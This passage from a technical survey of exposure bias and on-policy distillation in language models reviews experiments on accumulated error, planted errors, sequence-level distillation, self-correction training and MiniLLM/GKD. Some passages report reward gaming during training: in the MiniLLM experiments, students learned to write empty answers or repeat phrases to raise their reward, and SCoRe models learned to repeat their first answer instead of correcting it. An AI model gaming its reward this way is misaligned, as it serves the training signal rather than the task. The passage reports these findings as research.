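Arora and colleagues tested GPT-2 with 117 million parameters by having it continue 50-token prompts from WikiText-103 up to a total of 512 tokens. The excess error was 61% under greedy decoding and 70% under beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and keeps the most probable. It was 39% under plain sampling and 25% at a sampling temperature of 1.2. Because $\varepsilon_l$ doesn't depend on how the model generates text, the differences between these figures come entirely from the prefixes. Greedy decoding often fell into loops,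 in one case repeating a sentence about a broken blockade.

Perplexity, the standard score for language models, measures none of this because it is the exponential of the average loss per token on human-written text. In the GPT-2 experiment, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with $\varepsilon_l$ but only at 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. A developer who tracks only held-out loss therefore cannot tell whether a training method has changed the model's behaviour on its own text.

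The measured errors accumulate, but they remain very close to the linear end of the range between the *T*ε and *T*²ε bounds. At 512 tokens, an excess of 61% corresponds to an AccErr of about 824, while the *T*ε bound corresponds to 512 and the *T*²ε bound to 262,144. The paper describes the growth of AccErr with length as near-quadratic, which makes the effect sound larger than it is.

The choice of oracle is a more serious problem. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103. That model was also trained with teacher forcing, so its probabilities after three copies of the same sentence are a poor guide to what a person would write next. It might give a fourth copy a high probability, which would hide some of the error, or its probabilities might be erratic on such text, which would inflate the error. The tested model appears to have been GPT-2 without the fine-tuning. If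 so, the score mixes the effect of self-written prefixes with the difference between general web text and Wikipedia.

The gap between the two studies is wide. An excess of 39% under plain sampling is a ratio of 1.39, while He and colleagues, who also used plain sampling, found at most 1.03. Several differences could account for this:

- He and colleagues mainly used prefixes of up to 60 tokens, and Arora and colleagues generated up to 512.
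- The gap measures behind EB-C have an upper limit. KL has none, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the average.
- He and colleagues knew the true probabilities exactly, because they had built the source of the data.

Neither study varied these one at a time. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) measured excess error on synthetic text from a known oracle, using a length of 15 tokens because errors began to grow there. Because the oracle was known, the accumulation is less likely to be only a by-product of approximating it.

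Distillation offers another solution, because the teacher's probabilities are available at any prefix. *MiniLLM* (2023) replaces the oracle with the teacher, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) does the same for models that handle images as well as text. The score then measures whether the student copies the teacher less well on the student's own prefixes. It doesn't measure whether the teacher is worth copying on those prefixes, and the MATH500 test described earlier gives some reason to doubt that it is.

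A high score is not automatically a reason to use on-policy data either. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) trained small students only on fixed text, matching the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output. These students had clearly lower excess error than students from standard distillation.

### Shifted inputs

Exposure bias may do little harm on familiar inputs and much more on unfamiliar ones. In translation, the source sentence normally guides the output, but a model that processes the source poorly relies more on what it has already written. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by training German–English models on medical text and giving them legal, IT and religious texts and film subtitles. They counted hallucinations, which are at least partly fluent translations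 unrelated to the source. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" (we found him) as "Do not pass it."

They compared teacher forcing with minimum risk training, which samples several translations from the current model, scores each against the reference and moves probability towards the better ones. They also trained with and without label smoothing, a common regulariser that discourages a model from putting all its probability on one token. The table gives hallucination rates on the unfamiliar texts, with BLEU in brackets.

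| | Teacher forcing | Followed by minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% (9.7) | 29% (10.2) |
| With label smoothing | 33% (11.2) | 26% (12.0) |

On medical text, the teacher-forced models hallucinated in only 1–2% of translations, and minimum risk training left BLEU almost unchanged. Testing only on familiar inputs like this would have shown no benefit from it. Most of the hallucinations on unfamiliar inputs remained after minimum risk training, so exposure bias is at best a partial explanation. Minimum risk training also changes more than the source of the prefixes, because it rewards whole translations for their BLEU score.

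A second experiment in the paper avoids that problem because it needs only one trained model. Wang and Sennrich gave the model an unfamiliar source sentence and compared its probabilities for the correct translation with those for a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities for only the first few tokens. After that the probabilities were similar, so a model that had started on a wrong sentence had little tendency to return to the correct one. This also helps explain why, with label smoothing, hallucinations rose from 27% when beam search kept one candidate to 39% when it kept 50. A wider search is more likely to keep a translation that starts badly.

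Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that the underlying problem is generalisation. A model with enough capacity can match the training distribution under teacher forcing, and the prefixes it generates would then look just like the data. A harmful mismatch between the two therefore means that the model has generalised badly, by some standard other than likelihood. Schmidt regards many of the proposed fixes as forms of regularisation.

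This account of the cause is hard to dispute, and it fits the finding that the damage appears under domain shift. But it doesn't follow that any regulariser will work. In the table, label smoothing raised BLEU by 1.5 points but cut hallucinations by only 2, while minimum risk training raised BLEU by 0.5 and cut hallucinations by 6, so the two seem to fix different problems. Schmidt also preferred to study generation without a source text, because a source makes the model's own words matter less. The translation results suggest that a source protects the model only while the model can use it.

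### Planted errors

The tests so far use whatever prefixes the model writes. Experimenters can instead control the number of errors by planting them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make a later answer wrong.

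The condition with no errors is the important control, because any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 in that condition comes from the length of the context. Any further loss in the other conditions comes from the errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Both effects appeared. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, so scale had largely removed the effect of length, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

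Their explanation is that a model trained to produce likely text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes, because that continues the pattern. This differs from the usual account of exposure bias, in which the model makes errors because the prefix is unfamiliar. Training on prefixes that contain errors, with correct continuations as targets, could help in either case.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give the right answer instead of a likely one, or that removing earlier reasoning from the chat history may help. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which favours the training explanation, but their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. Showing a model only its most recent turns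 also helped, without any training, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully protect models from errors in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

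| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy, and with only 13 problems, chance could explain part of their losses. The open models lost much more, and other tests in the paper show the same pattern. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. One plausible reason these results differ from those for the running totals is that a reasoning model can ignore an old number and redo the sum, whereas these prompts made it study a flawed argument.

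A small set of open models wrote the drafts in this experiment, so most of the tested models were working from another model's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solutions repeatedly. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy.

Whether a wrong answer is attributed to the model or to the user may not matter much. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems. Five turns of wrong code, presented as the model's own earlier answers, cut accuracy by 36% on average. A single wrong suggestion from the user cut it by 45%. In multiple-choice tests on smaller models, even a randomly chosen wrong answer hurt performance when planted, and repeating it more often hurt performance more. The coding figures come from problems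 that each model had failed at its first attempt, so they probably overstate the effect on an average problem.

Training can reduce this weakness. Nam and colleagues planted mistakes in the prompts during RLVR, and their models became much better at ignoring such mistakes. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own answers over several attempts, so a model that passes a planted-error test can still fail to correct its own work.

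*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether extra text in the prompt is enough to distract small code models. Including a model's own failed program lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, while a similar amount of code from other, solved tasks did not lower it. This rules out length as the explanation. The test doesn't show whether performance fell because the program was the model's own or only because it was wrong. Distinguishing the two would require a failed attempt at the same task by another author.

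### A test to run before choosing the data

The test below combines prefix swapping with planted errors. It requires the student, a possible teacher, and a set of problems that each have a checkable answer and a reference solution.

1. Let the student solve each problem 16 times. Keep the problems with at least two right and two wrong answers, so that the wrong prefixes do not all come from the hardest problems.
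2. For each problem, find a student solution with a clear first mistake and cut it just after that mistake. Cut a second student solution, correct so far, at about the same point. Judge it by its steps and not by its final answer, since attempts that ended well are easier to continue.
3. Cut the reference solution at the same point, and make a copy with the student's mistake inserted.
4. Let the student continue all four prefixes several times, at the temperature it will have in use, and count correct final answers. Then let the teacher do the same.

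The scores in this table are invented to show how to read the result for 200 problems.

| Prefix | Student finishes correctly | Teacher finishes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, no mistake | 80% | 92% |
| Student's, no mistake | 78% | 91% |
| Reference with the mistake inserted | 33% | 76% |
| Student's, with the mistake | 30% | 75% |

The student scores 80% when it continues correct reference text and 78% when it continues its own correct text. With one continuation per problem, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this difference could be noise. The mistake lowers the score by 47 points in the reference text and 48 in the student's own text, so the drop comes from the mistake rather than the unfamiliar wording. A score of 60% in the second row would have meant that the student struggles to continue its own correct text, which is exposure bias in its original sense.

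The teacher's column shows whether on-policy distillation could help. Without a mistake in the prefix, the teacher scores 12 or 13 points higher than the student. After the student's mistake, it scores 45 points higher, so it can often recover where the student can't, and training on these prefixes is worth trying. If the teacher had scored 35% there, its feedback on the student's mistakes would be of little use, however poorly the student did.

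Repeating the test with cuts at a quarter and three-quarters of the solution shows whether the problem accumulates. If it does, the gap between the first two rows should widen with later cuts, a pattern that He and colleagues looked for and did not find.

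## Training on fixed outputs from a teacher or a person

The simplest way to train a student is on text that already exists. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, and remove any that resemble the test questions.
2. Have a teacher or a person answer each prompt, once or several times, and store the answers.
3. Discard answers that fail a filter, such as a check of the final result.
4. Train the student by teacher forcing on what remains, for a set number of epochs (passes through the data).

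Developers usually start here even if they plan on-policy training later. The student's own samples contain only what it can already do at least occasionally, whereas fixed data can show it behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey of post-training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes running into this limit. Reinforcement learning on two early models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. (A later 7B model specialised in mathematics did improve, so size was not the only obstacle.)

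Song and Zheng note that training on fixed data requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so developers can use a teacher model that they can reach only through a chat interface.

### Sequence-level distillation

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, derived this procedure for machine translation. Standard distillation worked one word at a time: at each position of a human translation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations, because a wrong word can affect the words after it. For a source sentence *x*, the loss is

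$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{y} \pi_T(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_S^\theta(y \mid x)$$

Apart from a constant, this is the forward KL between teacher and student over complete outputs. The sum runs over every possible translation. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, so computing the sum is infeasible.

One way out is to sample. The sum is an average over the teacher's outputs, so a few outputs drawn from the teacher give an unbiased estimate. Kim and Rush instead put all the weight on the teacher's most probable translation. Finding that translation exactly is also intractable, so they used the best result of a beam search, ŷ. The loss becomes

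$$L(\theta) \approx -\log \pi_S^\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_S^\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary teacher-forcing loss, with the teacher's translation in place of the human one. The table shows their English–German results for a teacher with 221 million parameters and a student with 84 million. The last column gives the average probability that each model assigns to its own greedy output.

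| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity on human translations | Probability of greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The student did better with a single output from the teacher, even though that output holds only about 1% of the probability and is a crude substitute for the teacher's whole distribution. Kim and Rush suggest that a small network wastes parameters if it tries to model every way of translating a sentence, and that the teacher's best translations are a simpler target. The last column is consistent with this, since the student put far more of its probability on one output. The student also became much worse at predicting human translations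 while getting better at translating, which is another case where perplexity on human text is a misleading measure of quality.

Limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation. When Kim and Rush fine-tuned the teacher itself on candidates from its own beam search, choosing the ones closest to the human translations, its greedy score rose from 17.7 to 19.6, even though its size hadn't changed. Its score with beam search rose by only 0.3, so much of the benefit came from making good translations easy to find without a search. This mattered in practice because the student with greedy decoding ran about ten times faster than the teacher with beam search. On a smaller Thai–English dataset, the gains were more modest, and word-level distillation was slightly better under beam search.

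### Long solutions from reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models typically sample the teacher's answers and keep the correct ones. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled several solutions per prompt from an intermediate version of the model. It kept only correct solutions and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The roughly 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. Creating the company's SFT datasets took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero, its model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

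DeepSeek-AI then fine-tuned six smaller open models on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. On AIME 2024, the Qwen students scored 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. R1 itself scored 79.8%. A 32B Qwen base model that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. These results are a strong practical argument for distillation when a good teacher exists. They are weak evidence about who should write the training text, because the distilled student learned from a much larger model, while the other student received only rewards.

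In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to design a public dataset of this kind. The table gives their measurements for successive 7B students, with DeepSeek's own 7B student in the top row.

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 51.3% | 38.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
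| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The last step added few examples but changed the questions and the teacher, so dataset size doesn't explain all of the progress. Guha and colleagues also report a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, but DeepSeek-AI reported 49.1%, which would cut the lead to 4.6 points.

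A newer example, *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), reports 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025 for a student with only 4 billion parameters, allowing up to 102,400 tokens per answer. The OpenThinker3-7B scores it lists match the ones Guha and colleagues published, which they obtained with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the gap between the two models. Even so, scores this high are hard to reconcile with the idea that teacher forcing fails on long outputs.

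### Choosing the teacher, the samples, the filter and the epochs

Most of the evidence here comes from Guha and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 examples and averaged each resulting model's scores on eight tests. The choice of questions alone had a large effect. Models trained on the best and worst sources of coding questions differed by 17.2 points, even though the same teacher answered all the questions.

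**Teacher.** A weaker model was a better teacher than the strongest one. On mathematics questions, students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 itself did clearly better on several of the tests. QwQ belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, so its text may have been easier for the student to learn, but the experiments didn't test this. Song and Zheng describe a similar pattern in pre-training, where, for a fixed student and number of training tokens, improving the teacher helps up to a point and can then hurt. The safest course is to try two or three teachers on a small sample.

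**Answers per question.** Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while holding the total number of examples constant. The results were close for science and code, but for mathematics 4 answers did best, followed by 16. They chose 16 because it yields far more data from the same questions. The 1.2 million examples in the final dataset therefore come from only about 75,000 questions, counting duplicates.

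There is only weak evidence that removing wrong answers from the training data helps the student. On mathematics data, students averaged 40.0 when GPT checked the answers and 41.6 when the researchers instead discarded answers at random to leave the same number. In a separate test on the 114,000-example dataset, verification lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. The final OpenThoughts dataset has no answer filter.

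One possible reason is that filtering shifts the data towards easy problems. If the developer keeps every correct answer, a problem the teacher solves 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 examples, and a problem it solves once contributes one. Limiting the number of answers per prompt reduces this effect. Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct answer, especially in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) used questions about dates to compare solutions filtered by their final answers with solutions whose reasoning the researchers had checked by hand. The hand-checked set gave 5–8% better results with the same number of examples, but checking by hand left fewer examples.

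**Epochs.** Small datasets need more epochs to give the student enough updates, and extra epochs require no more teacher time. After trying different settings, Guha and colleagues chose 13 epochs for datasets below 1,000 examples, 7 for those up to about 3,000, and 5 above that. DeepSeek-AI used two or three for its 800,000 examples.

### Recorded corrections and actual mistakes

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin et al., 2026) argues that teacher forcing cannot teach a model to recover from errors. But reasoning traces often contain recoveries, and a filter that checks only final answers will keep a solution in which the teacher corrects its own mistake.

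Self-reflection in a teacher's traces may be valuable. When Guha and colleagues removed it from 12,000 traces by looking for phrases such as "but wait", the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The average trace also shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 328, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing corrections alone. The mistakes in such traces are also the teacher's, and may differ from the student's.

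Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether recorded corrections teach a model to fix its own errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a mathematics problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and tried again without knowing whether its first answer was right. The researchers built two kinds of training data from the model's own attempts. For STaR, they kept the conversations in which the second attempt corrected a wrong first one, and for Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a separately sampled correct one. They also made versions of both with added examples in which both attempts were correct.

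The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from MATH. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
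| SCoRe (on-policy) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Nearly all of Pair-SFT's apparently large improvement over the untrained model came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. It corrected hardly any more wrong answers than the untrained model did. When correct pairs were added to the training data, the model no longer changed the outcome of any problem.

To find out why, Kumar and colleagues gave the Pair-SFT model both fixed first attempts from the original model and new ones it had just written during training. It got steadily better at correcting the fixed attempts and worse at correcting its own. The mismatch mattered even though the recorded mistakes came from an earlier version of the same model, which made the data semi-on-policy and much closer to the student than a teacher's text would be. As with the stored rollouts of 3 × 14 described earlier, the data may contain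 corrections for mistakes the model no longer makes, but none for its new ones. The model's remaining mistakes could also be harder to fix, but that is a less likely explanation because its first-attempt accuracy barely changed.

A coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro gave a similar result. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, accuracy fell 1.8 points between the first and second attempts with Pair-SFT and rose 12.2 points with SCoRe. Testing only on recorded errors would have made the two methods look about equally good.

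SCoRe also differs from Pair-SFT in its training method, which is reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage trains the model's second attempt at a problem while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Kumar and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning on fresh samples improved both attempts without widening the gap between them. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and it tended to learn the latter. Fresh samples removed the mismatch, but training also had to encourage the model to change its answer.

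Despite this result, a model might still learn correction from fixed text. The recorded corrections came from a model that spoiled more than three times as many answers as it repaired. DeepSeek's traces came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained to check its work. They show corrections within a single solution, where the student needs no instruction to look for a mistake. A developer can test how well students trained on such traces repair their own errors by giving them both their own first attempts and their teacher's, as Kumar and colleagues did, and comparing the results.

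## Training on the student's own outputs, step by step

Stored text can show a student the mistakes that other models make, or the ones it used to make itself. On-policy distillation (OPD) works on the mistakes it makes now. A training run repeats six steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. The method needs no reference answers.
2. Let the current student write an answer to each prompt, one sampled token at a time.
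3. Run the teacher once over each finished answer. Because the text already exists, a single pass gives the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position, and the teacher writes nothing itself.
4. Run the student over the same text and compare its probabilities with the teacher's at each position.
5. Adjust the student's weights to narrow the gap, leaving the teacher unchanged.
6. Discard the answers and return to step 1 with the updated student.

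Suppose that after "3 × 14 =" the student gives 52 a probability of 0.5 and 42 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.98. If the student writes 52, the update makes 52 less likely next time. The teacher also gives probabilities for what should come after 52.

Step 3 requires the teacher's probabilities, which a chat interface usually doesn't provide. Step 4 is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, the developer has to translate the teacher's probabilities into the student's vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this by assigning each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that matches the start of the teacher token. In tests with three teachers with different tokenizers, this method closed 34% to 44% of the gap between a 2B student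 and its teacher on mathematics and coding.

### Why the gradient usually skips the sampling

The student's weights affect the loss through both the probabilities in step 4 and the text the student generated in step 2. The usual update accounts only for the effect through the probabilities and treats the rollout as if it had come from a fixed dataset.

To see what this leaves out, take the reverse KL over whole outputs as the loss:

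$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S^\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_S^\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Choosing a token is a discrete event, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass through it. Reinforcement learning has a standard solution, the policy gradient, which *MiniLLM* applies to this loss. Leaving out a term that averages to zero, it gives

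$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\,\nabla \log \pi_S^\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}, \qquad r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S^\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The log-probability ratio $r_t$ acts as a reward for token *t*. It is negative when the student gave the token more probability than the teacher did. In the full gradient, token *t* is weighted by $R_t$, which also includes the rewards of all later tokens, because token *t* affects which tokens follow. Ignoring the sampling replaces $R_t$ with $r_t$ and gives exactly the gradient of the reverse KL at each prefix, with the prefixes held fixed. The usual form of OPD is therefore reinforcement learning in which only the immediate reward counts.

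With the probabilities above, the reward for writing 52 is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. Suppose the student then continues without correcting the error, where the teacher gives "Wait" a much higher probability, and the reward for that next token is −2. The full gradient weights the 52 by the sum of both rewards, −5.9, while the shortened one weights it by only the first, −3.9.

The shortened gradient therefore can't teach the student to avoid a token that leads to trouble later. DAgger had the same weakness in the example of the car near the cliff. But the shortened gradient is far less noisy than the full one, in which $R_1$, at the first token of a 1,000-token answer, adds up a thousand random terms, most of which have little to do with that token. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) says that leaving the sampling out makes training more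 stable and reduces computation. The sampling can also be left out with forward KL and other measures of the gap, for which the reward above would have a different form.

### ImitKD and MiniLLM

Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, adapted DAgger to distillation and called the method ImitKD. They first checked whether the teacher could recover when continuing the student's text. On a German–English translation task, a small recurrent student scored 28.6 BLEU and a Transformer teacher scored 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the student had begun, the score was 31.4, so the teacher made up about half of the difference.

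DAgger's dataset grows with every round, so training on it soon takes a lot of compute. ImitKD instead builds a new batch for each update. It draws each example from a fixed dataset and, with a probability that rises during training, replaces the reference output with one from the student. The teacher then supplies either its most likely next token or its full set of next-token probabilities. The table shows BLEU scores under greedy decoding for a three-layer recurrent student, whose teacher scored 34.4.

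| Who wrote the prefixes | Target is a single token | Target is the teacher's full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| The teacher | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| The student, mixed with human text | 34.1 | 34.8 |

The best student beat ordinary training on human translations by 4.8 points. Using the teacher's probabilities as the target on unchanged human text added 4.2 of those points, and student-written prefixes added the other 0.6. The student's own text also helped less when there was more data, because the fixed data already covered more cases. On a translation dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs, training on single tokens from the teacher's own translations gave 24.9 BLEU, and the two corresponding versions of ImitKD gave 24.6 and 25.3. With one twenty-fifth of the data, the teacher's translations gave 17.1, and ImitKD gave 17.8 and 18.6.

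*MiniLLM* differs from ImitKD mainly in keeping the full sum $R_t$, and it needed three corrections to make this work:

- The rewards are negative on average, so long answers tend to have low totals, and the student learned to write very short or empty ones. Dividing the sum by the number of remaining tokens removes this incentive.
- The teacher gave high probability to repeated phrases, so a student could raise its reward by repeating itself. To prevent this, *MiniLLM* samples each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, and reweights the result to allow for the difference.
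- To reduce noise, the program calculates the expected immediate reward over the entire vocabulary and doesn't rely on the one token that the student happened to sample.

In an experiment with a 125M student, the full method scored 27.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The score fell to 17.4 without the length correction, 22.3 without the teacher's share in the sampling, and 27.0 without the exact calculation. The distance to the teacher still shrank in these weaker runs, so a falling loss did not mean the text was improving.

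With the corrections in place, *MiniLLM* generally outperformed distillation on fixed text for students from 120M to 7B parameters. On a test of 500 instructions, GPT-4 scored the 7B student at 76.4% of the reference answers' score, compared with 73.6% for SFT on the teacher's outputs and 79.0% for the 13B teacher. With the teacher as oracle, the MiniLLM student's excess accumulated error, described earlier, stopped growing after about 150 tokens, but it kept growing for the students trained on fixed text. This is consistent with training on its own prefixes reducing the student's exposure bias. But the students trained on fixed text also used forward KL, so some of the difference may come from the loss.

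### GKD and the student share

Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), introduced by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer set the measure of the gap between teacher and student independently of the student share, the fraction of batches the student generates. Before each update, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the student share, the student generates the batch; otherwise, the batch comes from a fixed dataset. The teacher scores the text in both cases. GKD doesn't backpropagate through the sampling step, so it doesn't need *MiniLLM*'s corrections.

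The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each task. The students were T5 models with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters. The table gives their scores before distillation and the effect of the student share. The main settings for that share were 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Task | Teacher | Students before distillation | As the student share rose from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
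| Summarising news articles (XSum), ROUGE-2 | 22 | 13.4 (77M), 17.9 (250M), 19.6 (800M) | Both 0.5 and 1 clearly beat 0 |
| English–German translation (WMT14), BLEU | 28 | 25.6 (77M), 27.0 (250M) | 1 did best, and 0.5 also beat 0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 27.9% | 4.6% (77M), 10.2% (250M) | 1 beat both 0.5 and 0; a finer comparison showed steady gains above 0.25 |

(For the 250M student on GSM8K, one caption in the paper gives 10.16% and another 20.5%. The higher number is also the score of the 800M model, so it is probably a slip.)

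Averaged over the three student sizes, fully on-policy training raised students' scores from their starting point 2.1 times as much as the standard distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on mathematics. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, with no human summaries at this stage, also beat ImitKD and distillation on fixed text when both used the whole dataset.

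These experiments are good evidence for a high student share, because they vary the share while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. But every student had already trained on the fixed data before distillation began, for 100,000 steps with the smallest summarisation model. A share of 0 therefore meant more training on the same examples, now with the teacher's probabilities as targets, while a share of 1 brought in new text. A developer may still need to train on the fixed data first, because Agarwal and colleagues assume a student that already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. The outputs were also short, with limits of 64 tokens for summaries, 80 for translations and 320 for mathematics, so the results give little indication of how the best share changes for long reasoning.

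The gains were smaller when the training data covered many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues distilled on a mixture of 62 language tasks and tested on two suites outside that mixture. They report that the student improved by 1 percentage point on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the teacher had started about 17 points ahead. It improved by 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the teacher had started about 10 points ahead.

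The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. In another GSM8K experiment, both models had 800M parameters, but only the teacher had been trained on the task. The student started at 14.4% and ended above the teacher's 20.5%. Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with reinforcement learning by training on a weighted sum of the two objectives. When they rewarded summaries that the source article supported, the student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's, a result there would be no particular reason to expect from distillation alone.

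### Results with reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder case because their answers often run to thousands of tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares reinforcement learning with OPD, both starting from an 8B student already distilled on a teacher's outputs. The AIME columns show average accuracy and, in brackets, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

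| | After off-policy distillation | Then reinforcement learning | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
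| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

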